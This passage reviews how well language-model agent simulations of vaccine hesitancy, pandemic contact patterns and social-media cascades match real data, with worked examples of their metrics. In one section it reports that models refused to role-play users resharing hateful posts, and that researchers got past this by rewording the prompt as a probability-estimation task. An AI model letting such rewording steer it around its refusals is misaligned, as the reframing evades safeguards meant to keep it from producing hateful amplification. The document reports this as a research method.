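VacSim's agents have personas based on a survey with 13 million responses from the United States. Each simulated week, an agent reads news items and other agents' posts, learns the current rate of emergency visits for COVID-19 and any vaccination policy in force, and writes its own post. It then answers whether it would get vaccinated if offered the vaccine today, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely). Hou and colleagues count answers of 1 or 2 as hesitant.

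In early tests, they found that language models tended to favour vaccination and were easily won over by messages in support of it. They responded with prompts that told agents to be stubborn where appropriate, and with a mathematical adjustment. The language model gives a probability for each of the four answers instead of a single answer, and the program changes these probabilities with a "temperature" T:

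P̃ᵢ = Pᵢ^(1/T) / ( P₁^(1/T) + P₂^(1/T) + P₃^(1/T) + P₄^(1/T) )

Suppose an agent chooses among four answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, and the first two are hesitant, so its chance of giving a hesitant answer is 20%. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 makes the likelier answers even more likely, and the chance of hesitancy falls to 6%. At T = 2 the probabilities are closer together and that chance is 33%. The answers keep the same order of preference, but at very high temperatures each one's probability approaches 25% and hesitancy approaches 50%.

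For each language model, Hou and colleagues tried six temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0 and kept the one that brought hesitancy after five warm-up weeks closest to 45%, the real level at the start. Because they tuned the simulation to match the starting level, the match is not evidence of realism. The target is also close to the 50% that random answers would give. If nearly all of a model's agents want the vaccine, a higher temperature can move hesitancy toward the target by making their answers more random and less dependent on their personas. The researchers suspect that extreme temperatures had this effect on some of their models.

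Several language models were ruled out during testing. Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o mini stayed more than 20 percentage points from the target even at their best temperature. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed a check of whether a $50 payment reduced hesitancy more than a $10 one, and Phi ranked strong and weak policies in the wrong order in some comparisons. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 passed the check that GPT-4o failed, so greater general ability did not guarantee more sensible agents. All of these models are now old, and newer ones would need the same checks.

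Hou and colleagues then simulated 35 weeks with Llama-3.1 under several strong policies and compared the simulated hesitancy curves with the survey data. The closest curve had a mean absolute error of 2.82 percentage points.

That figure would be good for a forecast made in advance, but the researchers picked the best curve only after seeing the data. Suppose three curves each miss the data by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 points. On average, a single curve misses by 6 points, but the best of the three misses by only 3. The United States also had a mixture of policies, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, so there was no reason beforehand to expect any particular curve to match. A fairer test would have simulated the actual mixture, or at least reported the error of every curve. It would also have included a simple baseline, such as hesitancy staying at its starting level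 or continuing its early trend. Since the fitted temperature starts every curve near the right place, even a poor model would do fairly well in the first weeks.

A second test asked 18 university researchers in public health and related fields to rank six policies: weak and strong versions of payments, vaccine mandates and a programme of community volunteers. Hou and colleagues compared the experts' combined ranking with the simulated one using Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of policies two rankings put in the same order. Six policies make 15 pairs. Llama-3.1 agreed with the experts on 13 and disagreed on 2, which gives

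τ = (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.733

The p-value was 0.056, so a random ordering of the policies would agree or disagree with the experts at least this strongly 5.6% of the time. Hou and colleagues call this significant, although it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Llama-3.1 also had the highest score of four models. Some of the agreement probably came from how the models were selected, because the researchers had already dropped those that ranked strong policies below weak ones, and most experts would presumably expect $50 to persuade more people than $10.

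The experts ranked the policies by feasibility, acceptability and expected rather than measured results, while the simulation ranked them only by how far hesitancy fell. A language model trained on a lot of public health writing might reproduce expert opinion without predicting what people do. Hou and colleagues say the simulation is not meant as policy guidance.

### GABLE: from contact diaries to hospital admissions

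GABLE uses the language model only to estimate who meets whom after an outbreak has changed people's habits, a task epidemic modellers find difficult. It has no society of agents who talk to one another.

Mao and colleagues used a pre-pandemic survey in which people in France listed everyone they had met on one day, with each contact's age and the place. They took 650 of these diaries from ordinary weekdays. For every week from March 2020 to July 2021, they gave a language model each person's age and diary, the restrictions in force, and the latest numbers of cases and deaths. The model had to list which of the contacts would still take place. In the researchers' example, a 45-year-old's pre-pandemic diary listed eight people: two met at home, two at work, two in shops or similar places, one on public transport and one during a leisure activity. The model had to list which of these contacts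 would still take place in a week during the second national lockdown.

GABLE's prompt includes statements that people tire of restrictions, that some can't afford to lose income, and that compliance is never perfect. Pandemic fatigue in GABLE is therefore partly an assumption, although the language model determines how strong it is. The researchers also wrote rules that remove school contacts during holidays and keep household contacts from disappearing.

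The program turns the surviving contacts into a contact matrix in three steps.

1. For each age group i, it averages the number of surviving contacts per person with each age group j. The four groups are children up to 10, adolescents up to 18, adults up to 64, and seniors.
2. It makes the two sides of each relationship agree. Suppose there are three adults for every senior, each adult reports one daily contact with a senior, and each senior reports two with adults. The adults' diaries imply three contacts for every senior and the seniors' diaries imply two. The program takes the average, 2.5, so each senior has 2.5 such contacts and each adult has 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.
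3. The matrix enters the epidemic model. Leaving out virus variants, vaccination and differences in infectiousness, the rate at which people in group i catch the disease is

λᵢ = β × α(t) × sᵢ × Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × (infectious people in group j / all people in group j)

Here Mᵢⱼ is the matrix entry, sᵢ is the group's susceptibility and β is the transmission rate per contact. The correcting factor, α(t), multiplies every contact in the matrix by the same number to account for influences on transmission that the matrix leaves out. A value of 1 means the matrix needs no correction. The researchers fitted β to the weeks before the first lockdown, then fitted a separate α to total hospital admissions in each of 16 later periods.

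The estimated number of contacts fell from 12.67 per person per day before the pandemic to between 3.15 and 3.74 in the first lockdown, depending on which of three language models made the estimates. An independent estimate based on mobility data was 3.44. Over the whole period, the correlation with the mobility-based estimates was 0.85 for GPT-4o mini, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.60 for Grok 3 mini. This agreement supports the estimates only indirectly, because people can travel without meeting anyone, and Mao and colleagues did not check their estimates against direct measurements of contacts over the same period.

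### A good total with the wrong structure

If the correcting factor α is refitted for each period, almost any contact matrix can reproduce total admissions. Mao and colleagues showed this with the unchanged pre-pandemic matrix, which represents contacts in France as if offices, schools and restaurants had stayed as busy as before. The median α was 0.48, so fitting roughly halved all contacts. Total admissions over the study period came out only 2% too high.

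The age groups tell a different story, because the researchers had kept admissions by age out of the fitting. The same simulation put adult admissions 24.0% too high and senior admissions 10.2% too low. If we ignore the few admissions of children and adolescents, these errors imply that about 36% of real admissions were adults and 64% were seniors. For every 1,000 real admissions, the result looks like this:

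| | Real | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 357 | 443 | +86 |
| Seniors | 643 | 577 | −66 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,020 | +20 |

The two errors largely cancel in the total. They probably arise because restrictions reduced some contacts, especially at work and school, far more than others, while the correcting factor reduces all contacts equally. A government that used this simulation to decide whom to protect would underestimate the danger to older people, even though the curve of total admissions looked accurate.

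Contacts chosen by a language model gave a better balance between age groups. GPT-4o mini's matrices put adult admissions 10.2% too high and senior admissions 2.9% too low, while Grok 3 mini's put them 11.6% too high and 2.1% too low. Because α cannot change the pattern of mixing between age groups, these results are evidence that the pattern contained useful information. This is some of the best evidence in this group of studies, because the test used data that were not used in the fitting and included a baseline that could have performed better.

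No set of matrices was best for every age group, and those based on mobility data did particularly well for adults and seniors. When records of people's movements already exist, as they do for any past period, using a language model instead brought no consistent gain.

### Forecasts for the autumn of 2020

The language model might have an advantage in forecasting, because mobility records for future weeks do not exist yet. Mao and colleagues made 13 weekly forecasts, the first starting in the week of 14 September 2020 and the last in the week of 7 December. Each covered the next four weeks and used only hospital and policy data available at the start. To save queries, they used only GPT-4o mini. The language model estimated contacts for the first week, and the epidemic model used those estimates to project admissions. The projected admissions then went into the prompt for the following week.

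They scored the forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, for which lower is better. A forecast of this kind consists of a median and several ranges, each with a stated chance of containing the true value. For a true value y, a median m and K ranges from lₖ to uₖ, where aₖ is the stated chance that the value falls outside range k, the score is

WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σₖ ( ½aₖ(uₖ − lₖ) + amount by which y lies outside range k ) ] / (K + ½)

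The score penalises a median that is far off, ranges that are wide, and ranges that miss. With no ranges at all, it reduces to the ordinary absolute error. Mao and colleagues used 11 ranges, but one is enough to see how it works. Take a median forecast of 1,000 admissions with a single 80% range, so that a = 0.2:

| 80% range | Score if 1,100 are admitted | Score if 1,300 are admitted |
|---|---|---|
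| 950 to 1,050 | 73 | 273 |
| 800 to 1,200 | 60 | 193 |
| 500 to 1,500 | 100 | 167 |

Scoring penalizes a narrow range that misses the outcome and a very wide range around a median that was nearly right, so forecasters do best by stating their actual uncertainty.

GABLE's average score was 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with mobility-based contacts and between 3,047 and 4,148 for three statistical methods that extrapolate past admissions. GABLE's advantage appeared in forecasts two or more weeks ahead. For one week ahead, it scored 782 and the best statistical method scored 781.

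*Interval coverage* is the share of a method's predicted ranges that contain the true value. For 95% ranges, it should be about 95%. GABLE's ranges contained the true value in 50 of 52 cases, or 96.2%. The other methods' coverage was between 71.2% and 82.7%, so they were clearly overconfident. Very wide ranges would also give high coverage, but they would have worsened the weighted interval score.

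These are good results, but the comparison favours GABLE for reasons that have little to do with language models. The mobility-based version kept the contacts of the last observed week for the whole forecast, even if admissions were rising. GABLE's simulated population could react to the projected rise, and GABLE also accounted for school holidays in the coming weeks. A fairer comparison would add to the mobility-based matrix a simple rule that reduces contacts as admissions increase. Mao and colleagues did not test this, nor did they include the unchanged pre-pandemic matrix in the forecasts. The improvement could come from having any feedback at all, much as in New York.

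The 52 cases are also not independent, because the four-week forecasts overlap. Together they cover only 16 different weeks, all from the same wave in the same country.

GABLE beat the mobility-based version in 11 of the 13 forecasts. Its largest errors came in the forecasts starting on 12 and 26 October, just before the second national lockdown. These assumed that restrictions would not change, so simulated contacts were 51% and 38% higher than GABLE's own later estimates for the same weeks, and forecast admissions were much too high. The errors are partly excusable because the lockdown had not yet happened. But governments impose lockdowns in response to rising admissions, and GABLE simulates only the public's reaction to the epidemic. Its forecasts are therefore likely to fail when they matter most, when an outbreak becomes serious enough for the government to step in.

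### Policies that nobody tried

To find out how much of the error came from not knowing about the lockdown, Mao and colleagues repeated the 13 forecasts using the restrictions that France later imposed. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. By the fourth week, projected admissions were on average 12.2% too low, which suggests that GABLE overestimates the effect of restrictions.

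They then simulated policies that France did not choose. Keeping the late-October measures instead of locking down led to 45.8% more admissions over four weeks. Postponing the later relaxation by one week led to 5.3% fewer, and closing all schools at that point led to 11.4% fewer. The last two options have the same average score on a widely used index of how strict restrictions are, so a model driven by that index alone could not distinguish them. GABLE distinguishes them because its language model reads which places are closed and each diary records where people met. School closure cut adolescents' contacts by 45.3% and seniors' by only 2.4%.

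The direction of these effects is sensible, but their size is uncertain. Comparing two simulated policies cancels some errors, such as a β that is slightly too high in both runs. If the agents overreact to restrictions, however, the error remains, because their reaction is the difference between the runs. Testing GABLE on the policy France chose therefore gives only limited support for its estimates of the alternatives, as Mao and colleagues accept. They also report a correlation of 0.95 between changes in contacts and changes in admissions across their scenarios, but this does not independently confirm the estimates, because contacts drive infections in the model's equations. Comparing places that imposed different restrictions at a similar stage of the epidemic would be a better test, although those places differ in other ways too.

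In another kind of what-if experiment, set in New York, Chopra and colleagues told agents that the pandemic had already lasted 30 weeks longer than it had. The agents became less willing to isolate, which made the simulated wave larger. In a second run, they made the virus as contagious as the later Omicron variant. The wave grew but remained smaller than the Omicron wave, and they attribute the difference to pandemic fatigue. Fatigue may well have contributed, but Omicron also infected many people who were immune to earlier variants, and a run that changes only the contact rate leaves this out. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5's answers change when the prompt mentions a longer pandemic, but the study has no data on isolation to test whether New Yorkers' behaviour changed by the same amount.

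### Training-data leakage

All three studies simulate a pandemic that their language models' training data probably described. Such overlap between training data and the events used for testing is called *training-data leakage*. Chopra and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem, and VacSim's prompts mention COVID-19 by name.

Leakage could help a forecast in two ways. The model might have learned what happened in the particular episode, for instance that French hospital admissions fell after early November 2020, or it might have learned from accounts of COVID-19 how people generally behave in a lockdown. Only the first clearly makes the test unfair. General knowledge of lockdowns would be just as useful in the next pandemic, if people behaved similarly.

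Mao and colleagues tested for recall by changing how easy the episode was to recognise. Their normal prompt names France and gives exact case numbers, but it describes the disease only as a respiratory infection and leaves out the date. They compared it with a more heavily masked prompt and an open one:

| Prompt | Place and disease | Case numbers | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily masked | No country, unnamed respiratory disease | In words, such as "high" and "rising" | 1,380 |
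| Normal | France, unnamed respiratory disease | Exact | 1,298 |
| Open | COVID-19 in France, with the date | Exact | 1,241 |

The scores improve slightly as the prompt reveals more, as they would with leakage. But the differences are small, and removing the exact numbers takes away useful information as well as clues. Even the heavily masked version scored far better than the mobility-based one, at 2,443. GABLE's advantage therefore does not seem to depend on having the date, the country or the name of the disease in the prompt.

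The three prompts' similar scores could also mean that the masking failed to hide the episode. Even the heavily masked prompt describes closed workplaces, a ban on leaving home except for essential trips, exercise and groceries, and 33 weeks of restrictions. COVID-19 is the one pandemic that fits this description, so a model trained on text from after 2020 could recognize it. The researchers could remove these details too, but then the prompt would no longer specify which restrictions the model should respond to.

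A forecast published before the outcome is known would avoid the problem, since the outcome could not be in the model's training data. No one appears to have published such a forecast of an epidemic using language-model agents. Mao and colleagues describe some of their forecasts as "real-time", but they made them years later with the subsequent hospital data withheld, and they agree that the method still needs testing in a new epidemic. An upcoming ordinary flu season would be a convenient first trial, but it would test GABLE's main claim only weakly, because people change their habits much less for seasonal flu than they did for COVID-19. Testing that claim properly would require a new outbreak serious enough to keep people at home, and forecasts published before the hospital figures come in.

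## Simulated information spread tested against recorded cascades

Reposts usually leave a better record than infections do. Hospitals report how many patients arrived in a week, while social media data often show which accounts passed on a post and at what minute. Researchers can turn such a record into a test of a simulation in six steps:

1. Pick a post that spread, and collect the accounts that reposted it and the times at which they did so.
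2. Rebuild the follower graph, the network of who follows whom among those accounts.
3. Create one agent per account, with a profile based on the real user's biography, earlier posts and usual hours online.
4. Have the agent that represents the original author publish the real post.
5. At each time step, show the post to the agents that would see it, ask the language model whether each one reposts it, and note whom each agent got it from.
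6. Compare the simulated cascade with the recorded one.

The first step limits what the test can detect, because if every agent represents someone who reposted, no agent can make the mistake of spreading a post that its human counterpart ignored.

### Measuring a cascade

The *size* of a cascade is the number of people who took part. Its *depth* is the number of reposts in the longest chain starting from the original post. Its *breadth* is either the number of people who reposted the original directly or the largest number of people at any one distance from it, depending on the paper. Researchers also compare the share of participants who take each stance, such as hostile or sympathetic.

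*Structural virality* distinguishes a single large broadcast from spread that passes from person to person. It is the mean distance between all pairs of people in the repost tree:

ν = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Take a cascade of five people, who form ten pairs. In a star, four people repost directly from the author. Each of them is one step from the author and two steps from the other three, which gives four pairs at distance 1 and six at distance 2:

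ν = (4×1 + 6×2) / 10 = 1.6

In a chain, each person reposts from the one before:

ν = (4×1 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 1×4) / 10 = 2.0

The difference in structural virality between a star and a chain grows with size. A star's value stays below 2 however many people join, while a chain of n people has a value of (n + 1)/3, or about 334 for 1,000 people. The two small examples have the same size but depths of 1 and 4, so a simulation can match a cascade's size exactly and still get its shape wrong.

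### Early comparisons

Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *S³*, simulated how two news stories spread among social media users. One was the discovery of a chained mother of eight in China, the case that AgentSociety later used, and the other was Japan's release of nuclear waste water. They counted how many people had heard the news at each step and compared the curve with the real one. They also ran the two classical models, independent cascade and linear threshold, on the same data:

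| Mean squared error | Linear threshold | Independent cascade | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender discrimination | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.103 |

Of the three methods, the agents did best on one topic and worst on the other. All three produced curves that correlated with the real ones at 0.965 or above, but this is weak evidence for any of them, because a running total can only rise, and any two curves that climb quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

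The agents were only modestly good at predicting who would forward a message, with AUC scores of 0.66 and 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A simulation like this can still get the total number of forwards roughly right, because agents that wrongly forward the news offset agents that wrongly ignore it.

In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tested the shape of the spread by replaying 198 recorded Twitter cascades, each with 100 to 700 users, using a small model, Llama 3 8B. The simulated cascades had an error of about 30% of the normalised real values. On average they had roughly the right size and maximum breadth, but they were too shallow. Yang and colleagues suspect that their simple recommendation system and thin user profiles reproduced popular accounts broadcasting to many people better than they reproduced ordinary users passing a post on.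 They also point out that when many cascades are averaged, one that is too large can cancel out one that is too small.

### The missing-graph problem

A simulated cascade may also be too small or too shallow for reasons unrelated to the agents. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) studied three hateful posts and one harmless entertainment post on Bluesky, where follow lists and repost records are public. Huang ran an independent cascade on each follower graph with a transmission probability of 1, so everyone passed on the post as soon as an account they followed had shared it.

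| Post | Size | People reached with certain transmission | Direct reposts of the original | Depth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-trans | 2,241 | 182 (8%) | 1,891 | 6 | 2.51 |
| Islamophobic | 2,714 | 407 (15%) | 2,521 | 4 | 2.16 |
| Against diversity programmes | 2,929 | 712 (24%) | 2,566 | 5 | 2.29 |
| Harmless entertainment | 3,919 | 3,400 (87%) | 1,017 | 40 | 14.82 |

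Even when transmission was certain, the simulated spread reached only 8–24% of the people who actually reposted the hateful posts. The others had no path of follow links leading back to the author. They must have found the post another way, perhaps through a recommendation feed, a search, or an account that did not repost it and is therefore missing from the data.

No simulation that spreads the post only along these links can do better, however realistic its agents are. For the first cascade, the limit is 8% of the real size, so an agent model that reached 100% would have to contain an error. Size therefore can't be used to test the models here, and Huang compared them on percentages and shape instead.

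The missing links also affect the shape of the recorded cascades. Bluesky's data show who reposted and when, but not where they saw the post. Huang assumed that each person got it from the most recent earlier reposter they follow, and attached anyone who follows no earlier reposter directly to the author. In the anti-trans cascade, at most 182 people can follow the author, because transmission with probability 1 would have reached all of them. At least 1,700 of the 1,891 "direct" reposts were therefore attached to the author only because the reposter followed no earlier reposter. Huang reads the star-like shape as a sign that the hateful posts spread mainly through algorithmic feeds. That is plausible, but Huang's rule would produce a star however these people saw the post.

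Other datasets have similar gaps. Gao and colleagues simulated only the connections among users who had posted about the topics being studied and people linked to those users, because the full network was too large. On Telegram, a forwarded message names its source, and about half of the forwards in the collection described below came from channels the collection doesn't include.

### Friends and recommendation feeds

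One remedy is to give posts a second route to agents, through a recommendation system. In Yang and colleagues' simulator, posts spread much less when the researchers removed this system. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIDSim*, measured the two routes separately. Their agents see posts through a social channel (followed accounts and notifications) and an algorithmic channel (recommendations and search). A language model chooses the recommendations by matching posts to each agent's interests.

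Liu and colleagues tested the design on reactions to a leak of reviewer information at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in November 2025. They collected reposts on Weibo, comments on RedNote, and quotes, retweets and replies on Twitter. The language models simulating the users, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, came out in 2024, so their training data could not have included the leak. The test therefore avoids one of the main doubts about the COVID-19 simulations, which is that the models' training data may have included the events being simulated.

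The table gives the error in the total number of reactions with Qwen2.5. For comparison, the last column gives the error from assuming that every user in the dataset reacts exactly once.

| Platform | Users | Recorded reactions | MIDSim's error | Error if every user reacts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 130 | 114 | 4.7% | 14% |
| RedNote | 1,476 | 1,257 | 3.7% | 17% |
| Twitter | 1,067 | 1,674 | 2.4% | 36% |

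MIDSim's large lead over independent cascade, which was off by 82% on RedNote and 62% on Twitter, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule in the last column also beats independent cascade on both platforms and contains no model of people. The rule works because Liu and colleagues collected users who were involved in the event, which makes the number of users a good estimate of the number of reactions. The Weibo total is also so small that an error of 4.7% amounts to about five reposts.

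The classical models were also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues did not fit them to the data. They set the chance of transmission along each link to 1 divided by the receiving person's number of incoming links. If someone follows ten of the other users and all ten share the news, the chance that this person shares it too is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it is lower if some of the ten don't share it. The news therefore becomes less likely to reach people further along a chain. A fitted probability would have made a stronger baseline, although missing links would still have limited how far the news could spread.

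In MIDSim, an online agent sees posts from accounts it follows with probability 1 on Weibo and RedNote, but 0.055 on Twitter. Such a specific value suggests that someone adjusted it to fit the Twitter data, and there was no held-out event to check it against.

When Liu and colleagues removed one channel at a time, the version with both always did best. Of the single-channel versions, the social one did better on Weibo and the algorithmic one did better on RedNote and Twitter. The Weibo and RedNote results may reflect a real difference between the platforms. The Twitter result is harder to interpret, because a setting of 0.055 had almost closed the social channel before the comparison began. Interest-based recommendations also worked better than random or popularity-based ones. These results support including a recommendation feed in such simulations, but they don't establish how many people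 the real feeds reached.

### Agents that react to the text

The strongest reason to use a language model is that it can respond to a post's content, whereas classical models treat every post alike. Huang's study is the most direct test of this ability. Its first prompt told the model that it was a user with a certain profile and asked whether it would reshare the post. Models with safety training often refused to play this role for hateful posts. Every agent in a pilot represented a person who had reposted, but the agents amplified hateful posts only 0–5% of the time, compared with 92% for the harmless post. The pilot would have wrongly suggested that hateful posts hardly spread.

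Huang solved this by changing the task. The new prompt tells the model it is a research assistant and asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the user will reshare. The program then decides at random, with that probability, whether the user reshares. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini produced cascades in which 98–100% of participants were hostile for the hateful posts and 0% for the harmless one. Rules that ignore the text can't make this distinction when the population stays the same. Huang considers the ability to make it the main advantage of the agents.

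The new prompt also contains much of the answer. It specifies that hostile users with a record of engaging with toxic content reshare inflammatory posts at rates of 0.7–0.95, and that most users reshare uncontroversial posts that suit their interests at rates of 0.5–0.8. Huang's agents therefore have a written decision rule, and the language model recognises which part of it applies. Williams and colleagues could defend their epidemic model by pointing out that they had imposed no such rule.

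Huang compared the agents with simpler alternatives on four measures. The errors below are averages over the three hateful cascades. "Toxicity matching" is how much more often reposts connect users with similar records of engaging with hateful content than follow links do. "Outside community" is the share of participants from a different online community than the post's author.

| How users decide | Hostile share (points) | Toxicity matching | Structural virality | Outside community (points) |
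|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 0.67 | 0.039 | 1.06 | 1.99 |
| Probability based on toxicity record | 0.69 | 0.014 | 1.06 | 2.01 |
| Language model, no profiles | 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.57 | 2.04 |
| Language model, profiles but no information about neighbours | 1.38 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| Full language-model agents | 1.00 | 0.079 | 0.73 | 1.89 |

The full agents have lower error than the two simple rules on structural virality and slightly lower error on outside community, but higher error than both on hostile share and toxicity matching. They do not have the lowest error in any column. Huang also ran independent cascade and linear threshold models but left them out of this comparison, so the fixed-probability rule is the nearest substitute.

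Two of the measures are easier to match than they seem. According to Huang's labels, between 97.4% and 99.7% of the people in the hateful cascades were hostile, so choosing participants at random gives almost the right hostile share. For structural virality, always predicting a perfect star gives a value of 2.00, which misses the three real values by 0.32 on average, a smaller error than that of any model in the table.

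Huang tested the agents only on the three near-unanimous cascades, but also described three other hateful cascades that would have been a harder test. Their posts were more openly confrontational, and only 0.9–20.4% of the people who reposted them were hostile. In one, 54.8% supported the group under attack, so many of them presumably shared the post to condemn it. To reproduce these cascades, which were also 24 to 38 reposts deep, agents would have to distinguish people who spread a message because they agree with it from people who spread it in protest.

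The wording of the prompt also matters for predictions about moderation. Huang added various warning labels to the posts and found that the anti-trans cascade grew by 45% on average, while the other two hateful cascades changed by 2% or less. Huang compares this with evidence that labels can backfire among people. But the prompt describes hostile users as sharing inflammatory posts at high rates, and a label that calls a post harmful marks it as inflammatory. The simulated backfire may therefore follow from the instructions, and only an experiment with real users could show whether the labels would have the same effect on people.

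### Missing disagreement

Language-model agents can also get the number of reactions right while leaving out part of what people said. Liu and colleagues compared simulated and real comments on one RedNote post. The simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and lacked some of the opposing views in the real discussion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to give agreeable answers.

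One post is a small sample, but the simulated comments were also too similar to one another on all three platforms. On a measure of how much comments differ in meaning, real comments scored 0.56 on Weibo, 0.54 on RedNote and 0.40 on Twitter. Comments from agents with user profiles scored 0.34, 0.43 and 0.22, respectively. Without profiles, the scores fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.15, so profiles accounted for nearly all of the variety in the simulated comments on Weibo and RedNote, but about a third of it on Twitter.

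In a larger comparison, *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. Their agents voiced opposition, but less often than people did. They simulated reactions to news articles to help detect fake news, using DeepSeek-V3 to play users with personas built from real comments. For political news, 31.5% of the simulated comments were negative, compared with 36.1% of the real ones. For celebrity news, the figures were 3.7% and 5.8%.

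The cascades simulated by Gu and colleagues were close to the real ones in average shape. For political news, average depth was 4.45 in the simulation and 4.20 in the real data, and average structural virality was 2.93 and 2.81. However, they stopped each simulated cascade at a depth fixed in advance, which makes this agreement less impressive. They also report only averages for these two measures, and they ran no independent cascade or linear threshold model for comparison.

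A shortage of opposing comments matters most when researchers study how people correct a rumour. Corrections usually come from people who disagree with the post, so a simulation with too few of them may make a false story look harder to stop than it is.

### An outside shock on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran the most demanding test of timing. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They calibrated their simulation on March to May 2025 and tested it on June to August, a period that includes the war between Iran and Israel that began on 13 June. The agents' language model, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, so its training data could not have included the war.

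Each of the 100 agents represents a channel. The program also replays real messages from 20 other channels, called "wires", at their original times. Governments and state media run these wires. News of the war enters the simulation only through their messages, and no prompt includes a statement that there is a crisis or an instruction to post more.

The program sets the usual pace of each channel from its record in the spring. The expected number of messages from channel i in one hour is

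λᵢ = (messages per active day) × (share of days active) × (share of messages sent at this time of day)

If a channel is active on 90% of days, sends 20 messages on each active day, and sends 5% of its messages between nine and ten in the morning, it is expected to send 20 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.9 messages in that hour. The program uses this number to set how often it calls the language model. On each call, the model reads up to 12 recent messages and chooses what to write or forward, and it may publish more or less than usual. Antonakaki and Ioannidis capped the number of forwards separately because small changes to the prompt had made the forwarding rate vary from 2% to 24%.

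They compared the agents with two baselines that contain no language model. In the static baseline, channels post at their usual pace and repost their own messages from the spring. In the reactive baseline, the pace also rises with the square root of wire traffic, so four times as many wire messages lead to twice as many posts.

| June to August 2025 | Agents | Reactive baseline | Static baseline | Real |
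|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Messages about the conflict on 13 June, relative to the median day of the week before | 2.2× | 1.4× | 1.0× | 10.6× |
| Share of all messages about the conflict | 52.1% | 22.1% | 22.5% | 26.7% |
| Cascades that reached four or more channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Largest cascade, in channels | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
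| Overlap with real forwarding links | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |

The agents followed the rise and fall of attention in held-out data better than either baseline. Because the wires carried real reports throughout the test period, this tests how channels respond to news and is not a forecast. The reactive baseline is also weaker than it could be. It raises all posting equally when the wires are busy, so the share of messages about the conflict hardly changes. A rule that raised only messages about the conflict, in step with wire messages about it, would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the language model and how much from knowing the topic of the news.

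The agents' reaction was far too small. On the first day of the war, real channels sent more than ten times as many messages about the conflict as on the median day of the week before, while the agents sent only about twice as many. This was partly because the agents wrote about the conflict too much on ordinary days, which left less room for a jump. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had given each agent examples of its channel's posts, half of them about the conflict where possible. When they matched the examples to each channel's real mix of topics, the agents' first-day ratio rose to 3.0. They had noticed the problem in the held-out results, although they tested the correction on data from May. They also ran each version only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

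The baselines predicted who forwards from whom better than the agents did. The baselines follow each channel's habits, while the agents chose messages by content and made more than twice as many distinct links as the real channels. The ranking of channels by their position in the forwarding network correlated with the real one at 0.92 for the reactive baseline and 0.84 for the agents. Despite these figures, Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that their simulation identifies the most central channels better than the baselines.

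The agents' cascades were too large because many agents picked the same striking messages, while the baselines' were too small because each channel chose independently. Real channels fall somewhere between the two. The agents also wrote alike. The typical simulated channel scored about 40 times higher than the typical real one on a measure of how often different channels publish nearly the same content. Even when a language model gives 100 channels different names and styles, it can still make them react to the same report in much the same way.

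### Opinions over time

Some records can be used to test simulated opinions as well as what simulated people pass on. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) built networks of Twitter users who mention one another, with about 700 people discussing COVID-19 and 500 discussing the 2020 US election. They used the first 70% of the period to build the agents and the last 30% to test them. At each step, the language model Mistral-7B received a user's current opinion, attributes and memories, and the opinions of that user's contacts, then returned a new opinion between −1 and 1.

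The agents' mean error was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election. The best of four classical models had errors of 0.309 and 0.312. In that model, people average the opinions of contacts whose views are already somewhat similar to their own. Halving the error would be a large improvement, but several features of the test make this result uncertain.

The "opinions" are scores for how positive or negative a user's tweets sound, so an angry tweet in defence of vaccines counts as negative. Berjawi and colleagues chose the settings of all the models by their performance in the test period. They also calculated how strongly users are connected from mentions over the whole period, including the test period. Mistral-7B's training data may also contain accounts of both events.

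The baseline figures also have a problem. Two of the classical models let people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, neither model changes anyone's opinion, so the two should make identical predictions. Yet Berjawi and colleagues report errors of 0.371 and 0.450 for them on the election data, which suggests that the models started from different opinions or that the code contains a mistake.

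Most of the agents' advantage seems to come from the user attributes in the prompt, which include each user's earlier sentiment, emotional tone and stubbornness. Without these attributes, the error rose to 0.380 for COVID-19, worse than the best classical model, and to 0.299 for the election, only slightly better than that model. The classical model had none of this information about individuals. An ordinary regression with the same attributes would be a fairer comparison, but Berjawi and colleagues did not include one.

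## Simulated networks, attention and echo chambers compared with real platforms

In the opinion simulations just described, researchers took the network from records of who mentioned whom. In other simulations, the agents choose their own friends or whom to follow, and researchers can compare the resulting network with real ones. The network matters because it limits how far anything can spread, as with the Bluesky cascades.

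### Describing a network

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree distribution | How many people have each number of ties (a person's *degree*) | Most accounts have a few dozen followers and a handful have millions |
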